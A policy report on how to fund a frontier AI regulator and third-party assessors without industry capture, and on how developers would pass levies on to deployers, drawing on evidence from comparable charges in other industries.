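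Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting a pollution standard. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts.

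Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for false reports. These safeguards hadn't stopped them from misreporting.

The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the treated plants got them as a package. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also give good reasons to think the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the results, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by bribing the auditor. Random checks alone would do little if a plant could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

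The researchers raised the money in the central pool themselves, so the treated plants didn't pay for these audits. A pool that AI developers had to fund might work just as well, because no developer could withhold its share from a particular assessor, but the trial didn't test this.

### Assessors that developers hire

Like Gujarat's auditors under the old system, the IVOs in the July FRONTIER Act would depend on their clients to hire them again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

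If payments that depend on the result are banned, a developer can still influence an IVO, because it can pay the full fee for a harsh report and then hire someone else. An IVO with three clients that each pay $8 million a year would lose a third of its income if one left. An Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028 by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. It's unclear what this phrase rules out. It could bar an auditor from owning a developer's shares, or from depending on one developer for most of its income, and only the second reading would address the auditor's need for repeat business.

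The best argument for letting developers choose their assessor is that nobody yet knows the right way to assess a frontier model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer that opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and competition could produce better methods than a single official regulator would find. But assessors will compete to be accurate only if whoever chooses them wants accuracy. In Gujarat, plants hired their own auditors, and competition gave the auditors a reason to charge less and be lenient.

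Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that developers pay into a mandatory fund and that a separate administrator select the IVO for each job. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would include a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither developers nor the original IVO could veto. An oversight body would inspect a mix of randomly selected, high-stakes and disputed assessments. The proposal includes most of the changes made in the Gujarat trial, but not the accuracy bonus.

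Repeating a fifth of all assessments in full would raise the average cost from $8 million to $9.6 million, though repeating only the most important tests would be cheaper. Deciding which assessor is right when two disagree is a harder problem. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by returning to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so two honest assessors could reach different conclusions. A bonus for matching the second assessor might then reward conventional answers. It would be safer to reserve bonuses for tests with reproducible results and have an expert panel review the rest.

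### A standards body that the industry funds

If the regulator were modeled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, developers would no longer choose their assessors but would still help govern the regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the strongest case for this model. The president can now remove the leaders of independent federal agencies at will, so a private board could be more independent of politics than a public regulator. It could also pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to allow for civil servants.

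Thomas has several answers to the worry about capture. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public seats and 10 industry seats. The president couldn't fire them. A government supervisor could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one. Developers are also rivals, so for any given rule, at least one will probably want the body to enforce it against the others.

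Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power instead of charging developers directly, with upper and lower limits set in law. This would raise money from everyone who runs AI models and give each developer less leverage over the regulator. The lower limit would also prevent payers from underfunding it. But Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, and although the cost would be spread widely among users, a few very large cloud companies would probably pay most of the charge.

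Critics doubt that a public majority on the board is enough. Nguyen and colleagues point to "composition drift", in which public members' interests gradually change and the board stops focusing on the public's priorities. They want only non-industry money to fund decisions about what counts as "safe" and "tested", but would let developers pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because paying for equipment gives a company less influence over the results than paying for the work of setting the standards.

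*We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an engineer's blog post on Tech Trenches, criticizes Demis Hassabis's version, in which developers would fund the body and help design its first tests. Those tests would help determine which models count as frontier models. The post also questions the record of FINRA, whose member firms paid it $958.8 million in regulatory revenue in 2024. The law professor Andrew Tuch examined FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that only 18 investment bankers were sanctioned, none for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. This suggests a gap in enforcement but doesn't show that the funding caused it, since FINRA may have concentrated on brokers who deal with ordinary investors.

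The riskiest period for such a body might be its first few years. Under Google's proposal, developers would take part voluntarily until the process had been shown to work, so they could withdraw their money and access to their models just as the body was writing its first tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multiyear agreements that tie funding to model access, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. These agreements would help until Congress made both funding and access compulsory.

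### A compulsory public levy

A compulsory levy like New York's is the least exposed of the three designs to influence from developers. A developer can't choose a different state office for its New York business, and the office doesn't have to win contracts from developers. The EU's experience is also encouraging, since the platforms that sued over their fees still paid them.

Until New York settles its fee formula, each large developer has a reason to lobby the office for the version that suits it best, and the same officials may need those developers' cooperation after a safety incident. The state could have its tax department collect the fees, so that the people who investigate a developer never have to demand payment from it.

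A levy can't stop developers from lobbying the legislature to change the formula, cap the total or abolish the office, but neither can any other funding system. If the levy stays in force until lawmakers repeal it, developers at least have to win a vote to end it. If it has an expiry date, they only have to delay the vote to renew it.

### When the legislature holds the money

A regulator funded by taxes is still dependent, because a committee of politicians can withhold its money. The politicians have their own reasons to cut its budget, and they may also listen to developers that would prefer a weaker regulator. A $2 million cut would take away a fifth of the federal AI center's budget but hardly show up in a large spending bill. Developers have plenty of staff to lobby for such a cut. OpenAI's global affairs team grew from 3 people to 35 in eighteen months, according to the Tech Trenches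 post.

Tax funding protects a regulator from capture less than it first appears to. A developer can't legally punish the regulator by paying less of a compulsory levy, but if the regulator is funded from taxes, the developer can lobby for a smaller appropriation without publicly explaining why.

Combining levies and taxes helps only if the regulator can lose one without losing the other. According to the American Action Forum, the FDA can collect its drug fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level. This "trigger" stops Congress from using the fees to justify cutting its own share, but it would be dangerous for an AI regulator with opponents in Congress. In the earlier $260 million budget, taxpayers contributed $40 million and developers contributed $220 million in levies and service fees. With a trigger at $40 million, cutting the public share to $39 million would also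 block all $220 million from developers. A safer rule would reduce the fees in proportion to the cut, or let the regulator keep collecting them for two years while Congress reconsidered.

### Why a handful of payers makes this harder

Washington Mutual provided 12–15% of the revenue of its regulator, the OTS, even though the OTS had hundreds of other institutions to charge. Developer A's 43% of the levy is about three times that share. With only five payers, pooling the money doesn't hide where it comes from, because everyone at the regulator knows what would happen if A left. Five companies can also agree on a common position more easily than hundreds can, and a threat to delay releases would be more credible if they made it together.

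The small number of developers also affects who works for the regulator. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers and their contractors. An assessor may expect to apply for a job at one of the same five companies in two years, regardless of who pays their salary now. A public regulator could require staff to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed, and pay them during that year. It could also bar people from assessing a company in which they or their close relatives own shares.

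Having few developers has some advantages, because journalists and legislators can follow five companies closely and each developer has a strong reason to complain if the regulator treats a rival gently. These checks work only if the regulator publishes enough for others to compare how it treats each company.

Congress could also limit how much of the regulator's income comes from any one company. A limit of 25% of the $200 million levy would reduce A's payment from $85.7 million to $50 million and B's from $71.4 million to $50 million, leaving taxpayers or smaller developers to cover the $57.1 million difference. Building a reserve instead would avoid this gap. Saving $85.7 million over five years would add $17.1 million, or about 9%, to the annual levy, and the regulator could then run for a year without A's money.

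## How a developer's fee reaches deployers

How much of a fee a developer passes on to its customers depends mainly on how those customers would react to a higher price and on what makes the fee go up.

### Elasticity and the pass-through rate

An elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to a price. If customers buy 2% less of something when its price rises by 1%, the elasticity of demand is 2. If sellers offer 3% more when they can get 1% more for it, the elasticity of supply is 3. (Economists often give the elasticity of demand a minus sign, but it's simpler here to treat both as positive.)

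Developers usually bill business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, and a new fee adds 10 cents to its cost of supplying them. If the developer raises the price to $10.06, the pass-through rate is 6 cents divided by 10 cents, or 60%.

In a perfectly competitive market, many sellers offer the same product and none of them can influence the price. The pass-through rate for a charge on each unit is then:

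ρ = 1 / (1 + ε_D/ε_S)

Here ε_D is the elasticity of demand and ε_S is the elasticity of supply. With ε_D at 2 and ε_S at 3, the rate is 60%, as in the example. Buyers pay 0.6% more, so they buy 1.2% less. Sellers keep 0.4% less per unit after paying the charge, so they offer 1.2% less. At any other price, the two quantities wouldn't match.

The side less able to change how much it buys or sells pays more of the charge. Buyers pay the whole 10 cents if they can't cut back at all, and sellers pay it all if they can't change how much they supply. AI developers could be in the sellers' position when chips are scarce. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the cost of running a model depends on processors, memory and energy, and hardware shortages put a hard limit on supply. If every developer's chips were fully booked, the price would already be as high as customers would pay for that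 capacity, so a small charge wouldn't raise it.

The outcome is the same if the law bills the buyers. They would pay the seller $9.96 and the government 10 cents, for the same total of $10.06. This principle dates back to the 1870s. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends it to markets with only one or a few sellers.

### When developers set their own prices

Frontier AI is far from perfect competition, since a few companies sell different models and set their own prices. The opposite extreme is a monopoly. Assume a monopolist's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is always $2 per million tokens.

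Under linear demand, each $1 increase in price reduces sales by the same number of units. If the marginal cost is $2 and nobody would pay more than $18, the most profitable price is $10, halfway between the two. A charge of 10 cents per unit raises the marginal cost to $2.10 and the most profitable price to $10.05, so the pass-through rate is 1/2.

If demand has constant elasticity, a 1% price increase reduces sales by the same percentage whatever the starting price. The developer's most profitable price is then ε/(ε − 1) times its marginal cost, where ε is the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 3, that is 1.5 times the $2 marginal cost, or $3. The same 10-cent charge raises the price by 15 cents, so customers pay more than the charge.

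The two results differ because the demand curves have different shapes. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for Britain's former competition regulator, explains that a monopolist weighs a higher price against the sales it would lose. Under constant elasticity, each further price rise loses fewer sales than the one before, so the monopolist profits from raising the price further.

Nobody knows which shape of demand curve fits AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how buyers respond to prices, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. It finds short-run elasticities just above 1. Putting 1.1 into the monopoly formula gives an absurd pass-through rate of 1,100%. The estimates come mostly from day-to-day price differences between companies offering the same model, and the researchers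 say they can't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

*State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic (an elasticity below 1). The formula doesn't work in that case, because a monopolist could earn more by raising its price and selling less. Developers may not be trying to maximize this year's profits. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets their simple per-token prices as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth first. A developer that keeps its prices low to win customers might absorb a small levy for the same reason, but it also has room to raise prices if its investors want profits sooner.

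With several competing developers, the result lies between the extremes. Weyl and Fabinger use a number, θ, that runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. In the standard Cournot model, in which companies choose how much to sell, θ is 1 divided by the number of equal-sized companies. If marginal cost is constant, the pass-through rates are:

- Linear demand: ρ = 1/(1 + θ)
- Constant elasticity: ρ = 1/(1 − θ/ε)

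For five equal developers and an elasticity of 3, the rates are 83% and 107%, much closer together than the monopolist's 50% and 150%. So when every developer pays the same charge on each unit, pass-through of about 100% is a reasonable first guess. That guess could be too high if marginal costs rise with output, as they might when chips are scarce. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that more competition can reduce pass-through in that case.

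The guess also assumes that every competitor pays. In the Cournot example with linear demand, a charge on only one of the five developers would raise the market price by 17% of the charge instead of 83%. New York's revenue threshold exempts smaller developers, and a regulator may be unable to bill foreign companies that publish their models for free download. But these competitors may not hold prices down much. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, yet consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Since most usage stayed with closed models despite that gap, a price increase of a fraction of a percent is unlikely to make customers switch.

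### Why the form of the fee matters

All of these rates are for a charge on each unit sold. Most regulatory fees work differently.

A fixed fee doesn't depend on how much the developer sells, so it doesn't change which price is most profitable. Suppose a developer would make a profit of $900 million a year at a price of $10 and $880 million at $11. After a $40 million fee, it would make $860 million or $840 million, so $10 is still the better price. A $2 million charge for reviewing a model before release or an $8 million contract with a private assessor wouldn't change the best price either, because neither cost depends on how much a hospital or other deployer uses the model.

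Fixed fees can still affect prices later, because a developer that can't earn enough to cover the fee may leave the market or never enter it. In the Cournot example with linear demand, five developers would charge $4.67 per million tokens and four would charge $5.20, or 11% more. The increase would be smaller if a small developer left, since the model assumes equal companies selling identical products. A developer could also stay in the market but spend less on training its next model. Contrary to the theory, some companies set prices by adding a share of overheads to each product's cost. RBB Economics accepts that businesses may sometimes pass on fixed costs.

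A per-unit charge affects prices sooner, and it would be largest, relative to price, for cheap models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative prices in line with the market in September 2026. The most capable models cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written, while small models cost $0.20 and $1.20. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would be 2% of the $5 price but half of the $0.20 price. Placing the heavier burden on cheap models makes little sense for a safety regulator, which is presumably more concerned about the expensive ones.

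A levy on revenue takes a fraction t of every dollar of sales. The developer keeps (1 − t)p from each unit and spends c on supplying it. It therefore sets its price as if its marginal cost had risen from c to c/(1 − t). Under constant elasticity, a monopolist charges:

p = [ε/(ε − 1)] × c/(1 − t)

With the same elasticity of 3 and marginal cost of $2, a 1% levy raises the price from $3 to about $3.03. The levy on each sale is also about 3 cents, so the customer pays all of it and the developer still keeps $3. Under linear demand, the same 1% levy comes to 10 cents per sale but raises the price only from $10 to $10.01.

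If a developer's marginal cost were zero, a revenue levy wouldn't change its most profitable price. The price that brings in the most revenue is the same whether the developer keeps 99% of that revenue or all of it. Training an AI model is a sunk cost, but answering each request uses chips and electricity, so the marginal cost is above zero. The lower the marginal cost is relative to the price, the less reason a developer has to pass on a revenue levy.

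| Form of fee | Pass-through, linear demand | Pass-through, constant elasticity | Main long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | Can keep small developers out |
| Per unit | 50% | 150% | Discourages use, especially of cheap models |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 100% | Reduces the return on new models |

The rates in the table are short-run results for the monopolist in these examples, and other numbers would change some of them.

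### Sharing a fixed bill by revenue

The levy in the five-developer example isn't a simple tax on revenue, because the regulator collects $200 million however much the developers sell. With revenue as the measure of size, the formula for dividing the bill is:

F_i = B × R_i/ΣR

B is still the total bill, and R_i is the developer's revenue. If developer i sells one more dollar's worth while the others' sales stay the same, its share of the total grows. But the total grows too, which lowers the rate on every dollar it was already earning. Differentiating the formula gives the increase in its fee:

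dF_i/dR_i = B/ΣR − B × R_i/(ΣR)² = (B/ΣR)(1 − s_i)

Here s_i is the developer's share of total revenue. The average rate, B/ΣR, is $200 million divided by $140 billion, or about 0.143%. The marginal rate, which is the rate on one more dollar of sales, is lower than the average rate for every developer and lowest for the largest.

| Developer | Share of revenue | Average rate | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
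| A | 42.9% | 0.143% | 0.082% |
| B | 35.7% | 0.143% | 0.092% |
| C | 14.3% | 0.143% | 0.122% |
| D | 5.7% | 0.143% | 0.135% |
| E | 1.4% | 0.143% | 0.141% |

If A found $1 billion of new business, its fee would rise by about $810,000, and the other four would together pay that much less. If A took the $1 billion from B instead, total revenue wouldn't change, and A's fee would rise by the full 0.143% of the $1 billion, or $1.43 million.

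Only the marginal rate affects a profit-maximizing price. A pays 0.143% of its revenue to the regulator, but under constant elasticity it would raise its prices by only about 0.082% and bear the rest itself. A company that paid the whole bill would have a marginal rate of zero, so its revenue levy would work exactly like a fixed fee.

Counting revenue from a conglomerate's other businesses has a similar effect. In the earlier example, it nearly doubled A's bill, but it would also cut A's marginal rate to 0.007%, so A would have almost no reason to raise its prices in the short run. If New York splits its bill among developers according to group revenue, Google's share could be large but have little effect on the price of Gemini.

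### What a deployer would pay

A deployer that spends $1 million a year on models would pay at most about $1,430 more if developers passed on 100% of the average rate. If A followed its marginal rate instead, its customers would pay about $820 more on the same spending. A pass-through rate of 150% would raise the $1,430 increase to about $2,140.

At the illustrative frontier prices, a levy of $1,430 per $1 million would add 0.7 cents to the $5 price for a million tokens read and 4.3 cents to the $30 price for a million tokens written. If the hospital's software reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each consultation, the model costs 8 cents per consultation, or $40,000 a year for half a million consultations. The levy would add $57 a year.

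The hospital's software vendor might buy access from the developer, from a cloud company or from a marketplace such as OpenRouter. If each seller passes on a share of its cost increase, the overall pass-through rate is the product of the separate rates. With rates of 100% for the developer, 80% for the reseller and 50% for the vendor, 40% of the levy would reach the hospital, or $572 out of $1,430.

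The dollar amount can also grow as companies add percentage markups. OpenRouter charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credits, so a $1,430 increase in the vendor's model bill would cost it about $1,509. If the vendor always sets its price at two and a half times what it pays for the model, the hospital and the vendor's other customers would together pay about $3,770 more. Their bills would still rise by only 0.143%, because the same markups already apply to the more than $2.6 million they would be paying without the increase.

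Many vendors charge a fixed subscription per user, which would probably delay any increase until the contract came up for renewal.

These figures depend on the invented total of $140 billion in revenue, and real estimates go out of date quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A $200 million levy would have been 2.4% of that $8.4 billion, or about $23,800 per $1 million spent. The Menlo estimate leaves out consumer subscriptions and is well over a year old, so a range is more useful than a single number. The table shows how much a levy would add to $1 million of model spending if developers passed on the average rate in full.

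| Regulator's yearly levy | Developers' revenue: $50 billion | $140 billion | $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 | $71 | $25 |
| $28 million | $560 | $200 | $70 |
| $200 million | $4,000 | $1,430 | $500 |
| $1 billion | $20,000 | $7,140 | $2,500 |

The first two rows match the federal AI center's current budget of about $10 million and its request for fiscal 2027. Even a $1 billion levy would add only 2% to deployers' costs if developers had just $50 billion in revenue. The choice of model affects costs far more, since the illustrative frontier prices are 25 times those of the small models. A deployer would save more by sending a few routine tasks to a cheaper model than by avoiding the levy entirely.

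### Can a law make developers bear the cost?

Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies, "rather than end users", should bear the cost of verification because the companies create risks and profit from their products. They add that companies know more than anyone else about the risks of their own products but may spend too little on understanding those risks. These are good reasons to bill developers, but developers can still raise their prices in response.

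Their main example is the fees drug companies pay for the review of new medicines. This example supports their case better than a levy on sales would, because a review fee is a fixed cost and gives the company little reason to charge more for each pill. But they also want organizations that adopt AI to contribute to the fund eventually, so the hospital's vendor could pay twice, once through the price of the model and again through its own fee.

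Faivre and Cen point out that if a tax is meant to discourage a harmful activity, passing it on to customers may be how it works, because higher prices lead them to use less of the product. A levy that only funds a regulator isn't meant to discourage use, so lawmakers may reasonably want to stop developers from passing it on to hospitals.

Maryland tried to limit how companies passed on its tax on digital advertising. The state enacted the tax in 2021 for companies with at least $100 million in worldwide revenue, according to Venable (2025), a law firm. The legislature soon barred these companies from directly passing the cost on to customers "by means of a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item", as quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2025). In August 2025 that court unanimously held that the ban violated the right to free speech.

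National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax “Pass-Through” Ban* (2025) explains that companies could still raise their prices to cover the tax under the ban, as long as they didn't tell customers why. The court therefore treated the ban as a limit on speech. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Ad Tax Provision Falls to First Amendment Challenge* (2025) is accurate, but the article's opening line overstates the ban by describing it as a restriction on passing the tax on to customers. PwC (2025) notes that the ruling covered only how companies could communicate the cost and left other challenges to the tax undecided.

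The ruling doesn't bind courts in New York, which is in a different federal circuit, but a similar ban there would face the same argument. A ban also wouldn't help deployers much, because a developer could drop the surcharge and add 0.143% to its ordinary price. Its customers would then pay the same amount and know less about where the money went.

To stop developers from passing on the levy, a legislature would have to control their prices. Ordinary price regulation could leave deployers worse off. Under one common system, according to the economics consultancy Oxera (2018), the regulator sets a company's allowed revenue high enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable return. In theory, customers then pay close to 100% of any cost increase. The law would therefore have to exclude the levy from the costs that developers could recover.

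Price controls would also be very hard to run in this market. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its position for only a few months, and that the price of matching 2023's best models has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. Officials would have to set prices for new products constantly and detect a fee-driven increase of a seventh of 1% among much larger price changes. This work would cost far too much to justify saving a deployer $1,430.

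Lawmakers can make developers more likely to bear the cost by choosing the right kind of fee. Equal fixed shares give developers no short-run reason to raise prices but are very hard on a small developer such as E. Charging a fixed amount for each size band could avoid most of this problem. If A and B paid $75 million each, C $30 million, D $15 million and E $5 million, the regulator would still collect $200 million, and selling a little more wouldn't raise a developer's fee unless it moved the developer into a higher band. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale that accounts for the assessors' expected workload, which could work in much the same way.

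Over several years, though, even a fixed fee makes developing models less profitable, which may hurt deployers by weakening competition or slowing improvements to the models. There is therefore no guarantee that developers will bear the full cost of any fee forever.

Lawmakers could still stop developers from using the levy as an excuse to charge more. A developer that added a 1% "AI safety fee" to every invoice would collect $10,000 on $1 million of sales, about seven times what it owed the regulator. Lawmakers could prohibit developers from describing more than the actual levy as a government charge. That rule would probably have a better chance in court than Maryland's ban because it would target a misleading statement instead of an accurate one.

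## What charges in other industries show about pass-through

New York hasn't sent its first bills, so nobody has seen how an AI developer responds to a levy. Companies in other industries have paid similar charges for years, but the evidence on how they responded varies in quality. Economists have studied actual prices most closely for digital services taxes. For the other charges, the best evidence is often just what appears on customers' bills.

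| Charge | Legal payer | How it reaches customers | Amount | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Large online companies | Surcharges on ads, higher fees for marketplace sellers | 2–3% of certain local revenue in four large European countries | Amazon passed on roughly the full tax in most countries; Meta added no surcharge until July 2026 |
| US Universal Service Fund | Telephone carriers | A line on the phone bill | 42.0% of interstate and international revenue in late 2026 | Many carriers bill customers for it; the effect on total prices is less clear |
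| SEC Section 31 fee | Stock exchanges and FINRA | Charges to brokers, then to investors | $20.60 per $1 million of sales | Brokers' charges to customers follow the official rate |
| US nuclear annual fee | Reactor owners | Regulated electricity rates, where a state sets them | $5.554 million per reactor | Regulated utilities can recover it; plants selling at market prices have no direct way to |

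### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of what a large online company earns from users in one country, for example through advertising or running a marketplace. France, Italy and Spain charge 3%, and Britain charges 2%. Like New York's levy, these taxes apply only above a revenue threshold, which is €750 million worldwide in the three EU countries. Five companies paid about 90% of the British tax, as Langenmayr and Muddasani note in *Navigating the Amazon* (2025).

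Amazon and Google started charging customers for the British tax within months. Amazon raised its fees for sellers in Britain by 2% in September 2020, PYMNTS reported. Google followed in November with surcharges of 2% on ads shown in Britain and 5% on ads shown in Austria. According to Google's *Jurisdiction-specific surcharges*, each surcharge is a separate line on the invoice and applies wherever the advertiser is based.

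Google hasn't always passed the whole tax on to customers. In 2021, it introduced a 2% surcharge for France's 3% tax and said the surcharge covered only part of the cost. The surcharge will rise to 3% in January 2027 for customers of its ad-buying tool, Display & Video 360 (Google, *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360*).

Meta waited much longer to pass on the taxes. In July 2026, when the British tax was more than six years old, it began charging advertisers fees equal to each country's tax rate. Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Hikes Fees for Advertisers to Cover Europe’s Digital Taxes* (2026) reports that the company told advertisers it had absorbed the taxes until then. Search Engine Land's *Meta is passing Europe’s digital taxes directly to advertisers* quotes an example from Meta's email, in which $100 of ads shown in Italy costs $103 before VAT.

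When a company adds a surcharge, the total price its customers pay can change by a different amount. Google and Meta, for example, sell most of their ads by auction. If Google adds a 5% surcharge, an advertiser that will pay at most €1.05 for a click can cut its bid from €1.05 to €1.00. The advertiser still pays €1.05 in total, so Google bears the cost even though the invoice charges the advertiser for it.

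Studies of actual prices are therefore much more informative than announcements. Langenmayr and Muddasani collected data on the fees Amazon charged other sellers for storing, packing and delivering their goods between December 2017 and February 2022. They compared four countries that introduced a tax with Germany, which didn't. In the 2025 version of their paper, they reported that fees rose on average by about half of the tax, but most of their estimates for individual countries were higher. Fees rose by 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, close to the 3% tax. In the revised version (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026), they conclude that fees rose by roughly the full amount of the tax in most countries.

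The British estimate is a reason for caution, because fees there rose by 6.8% after a 2% tax, and something besides the tax probably pushed them up.

Sellers then raised their prices. The researchers compared products from outside sellers with identical products that Amazon sold directly, since the tax didn't apply to Amazon's direct sales. Outside sellers' prices rose by an extra 0.8% in Italy, 1.7% in Britain, 2.2% in France and 2.6% in Spain. For a typical British item, Amazon owed about 9 pence in tax, and the price before VAT rose by 12 to 25 pence. The increase may have exceeded the tax because sellers rounded up to prices ending in 99 pence, or because Amazon also raised its sales commissions, which the researchers couldn't track over time.

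Amazon passed on less in Italy, where its fees rose by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. It had a smaller share of the market there than in Spain or Germany and may have wanted to attract sellers. In Spain, the increase came six months after the tax, when Amazon published its next list of fees. The researchers found no price increase for books in France and Spain, where publishers set the prices and the law limits discounts on new books.

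Amazon said it had "no choice" but to pass the French tax on to sellers, according to Tax Notes, though its fees in Italy and Meta's long delay suggest that it did have a choice.

Pass-through can also be much lower when a charge affects only some products. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) studied two increases in Amazon's fees on some products and estimated that consumers paid about 45% of the increases. These were ordinary fee increases, so the comparison with the taxes is only suggestive.

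Forecasts made before these studies differed on who would bear the tax. An impact assessment of the French tax, cited by the Tax Foundation, predicted that consumers would bear 55%, sellers 40% and the digital companies only 5%. Econofact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* raises the possibility that companies would bear more, because serving another user costs them so little. Amazon's results fit the first forecast better, but Amazon has to pay to pack and deliver each parcel. Showing one more ad costs Meta almost nothing, which may help explain why it waited. The cost of serving another user of an AI model is somewhere in between.

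*Global spillovers of taxation in the online advertising market* (2025) found that higher corporate taxes on Facebook had a sizeable effect on its ad prices. In simple theory, a tax on pure profit wouldn't do this, because the most profitable price stays the same. A fixed fee on AI developers could also affect prices, even though it shouldn't in simple theory.

### The telephone subsidy

American telephone carriers pay into the Universal Service Fund, the subsidy at issue in the 2025 Supreme Court case. Their payments have risen to 42.0% of their interstate and international revenue for the last quarter of 2026, according to USAC (2026), which runs the fund.

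Many carriers add a line to customers' bills to recover their Universal Service Fund contributions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). They can't use that line to collect more than the official percentage, which was 38.8% under the FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026). A customer with $10 of interstate charges could therefore pay at most $3.88 through that line.

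Carriers bill customers for their contributions so often that the FCC adjusts for it. These line items count as carrier revenue, so without the adjustment carriers would owe contributions on the money they collect to cover contributions. USAC's *Contribution Factors* lists a reduction of 27.8% for the third quarter. If every carrier billed the full 38.8%, the line items would make up almost the same share of combined revenue, 28%. The adjustment therefore seems to be based on nearly complete billing, but it doesn't measure what happened to prices.

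Suppose a carrier adds a $3.88 line item to a $30 plan and cuts the plan's price to $28. The customer pays $31.88, which is $1.88 more than before, or about half the new charge. Another carrier could add the same line item and raise the plan's price to $31, and both bills would show a charge of $3.88. The FCC's limit stops carriers from exaggerating the line item but leaves them free to change the rest of the price.

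The fund also shows that when customers have alternatives, the revenue it draws on can shrink. As carriers' voice revenue falls, the rate on what remains has to rise to raise the same amount. Using 2004 data, the Mercatus Center's *The Irony of Transparency* found that mobile customers were very sensitive to the price of a minute, so they made fewer calls because of surcharges as well as paying them. An AI levy could have a mild version of this problem if business moved to models whose developers didn't pay the levy.

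Some proposals would make online companies contribute to the Universal Service Fund. Brattle's *The Economics of USF Reform* (2025), a report on the website of the trade group INCOMPAS, argues that these companies would also pass the cost on. No such fee exists yet, so this is a prediction based on economic principles and industry trends.

### Securities charges

Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires US stock exchanges and FINRA to pay the SEC a fee based on the value of securities sold. The law doesn't specify how they must raise the money. They charge brokers, and brokers generally charge the customers who sell. Brokers often call this an "SEC fee", but the SEC considers the label inaccurate because the agency doesn't charge brokers or investors.

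The SEC cut the rate from $27.80 per million dollars of sales to zero in May 2025 because it expected to have already collected its full appropriation for the year (SEC, 2025). It then set a rate of $20.60 from April 4, 2026 (SEC, 2026). A notice from the broker ESI shows its customers' charge rising from zero to exactly $20.60 at the same time, which is almost complete pass-through as a line item.

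The amount customers pay doesn't always match the fee. Robinhood, a broker that charges no commission on stocks, doesn't pass on the fee for stock sales of $500 or less, and rounds it up to the next cent on larger ones. The fee on a $600 sale is about 1.2 cents, so the customer pays 2 cents. Robinhood also charges a flat 4 cents per options contract to cover several other regulatory and clearing fees. It bases this charge on an average and says it may exceed what Robinhood pays for a given trade.

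FINRA charges brokers a trading activity fee of $0.000195 per share sold in 2026, up from $0.000166 the year before, and Robinhood passes it on to customers for sales of more than 50 shares. FINRA also charges each broker an annual assessment on its gross income. A broker with $1 billion in revenue would owe about $680,000, or 0.07%. Robinhood's list of customer fees includes the trading fee but not the assessment. Customers may still pay for the assessment through other prices, or Robinhood may absorb it. The AI levy in the five-developer example looks much more like the assessment than the trading fee.

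### Nuclear fees

The US nuclear regulator charges the same annual fee of $5.554 million per reactor whether its owner sells power at regulated rates or at market prices. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so the fee comes to about 70 cents per megawatt-hour.

In states that regulate electricity rates, a utility can ask the state's commission to count a regulatory fee as an operating cost. If the commission agrees, the fee becomes part of the rates that households and businesses pay, and most of them can't switch to another utility. The utility may have to wait until the next rate review to recover the fee, and may recover a little more or less than it paid if sales differ from the forecast.

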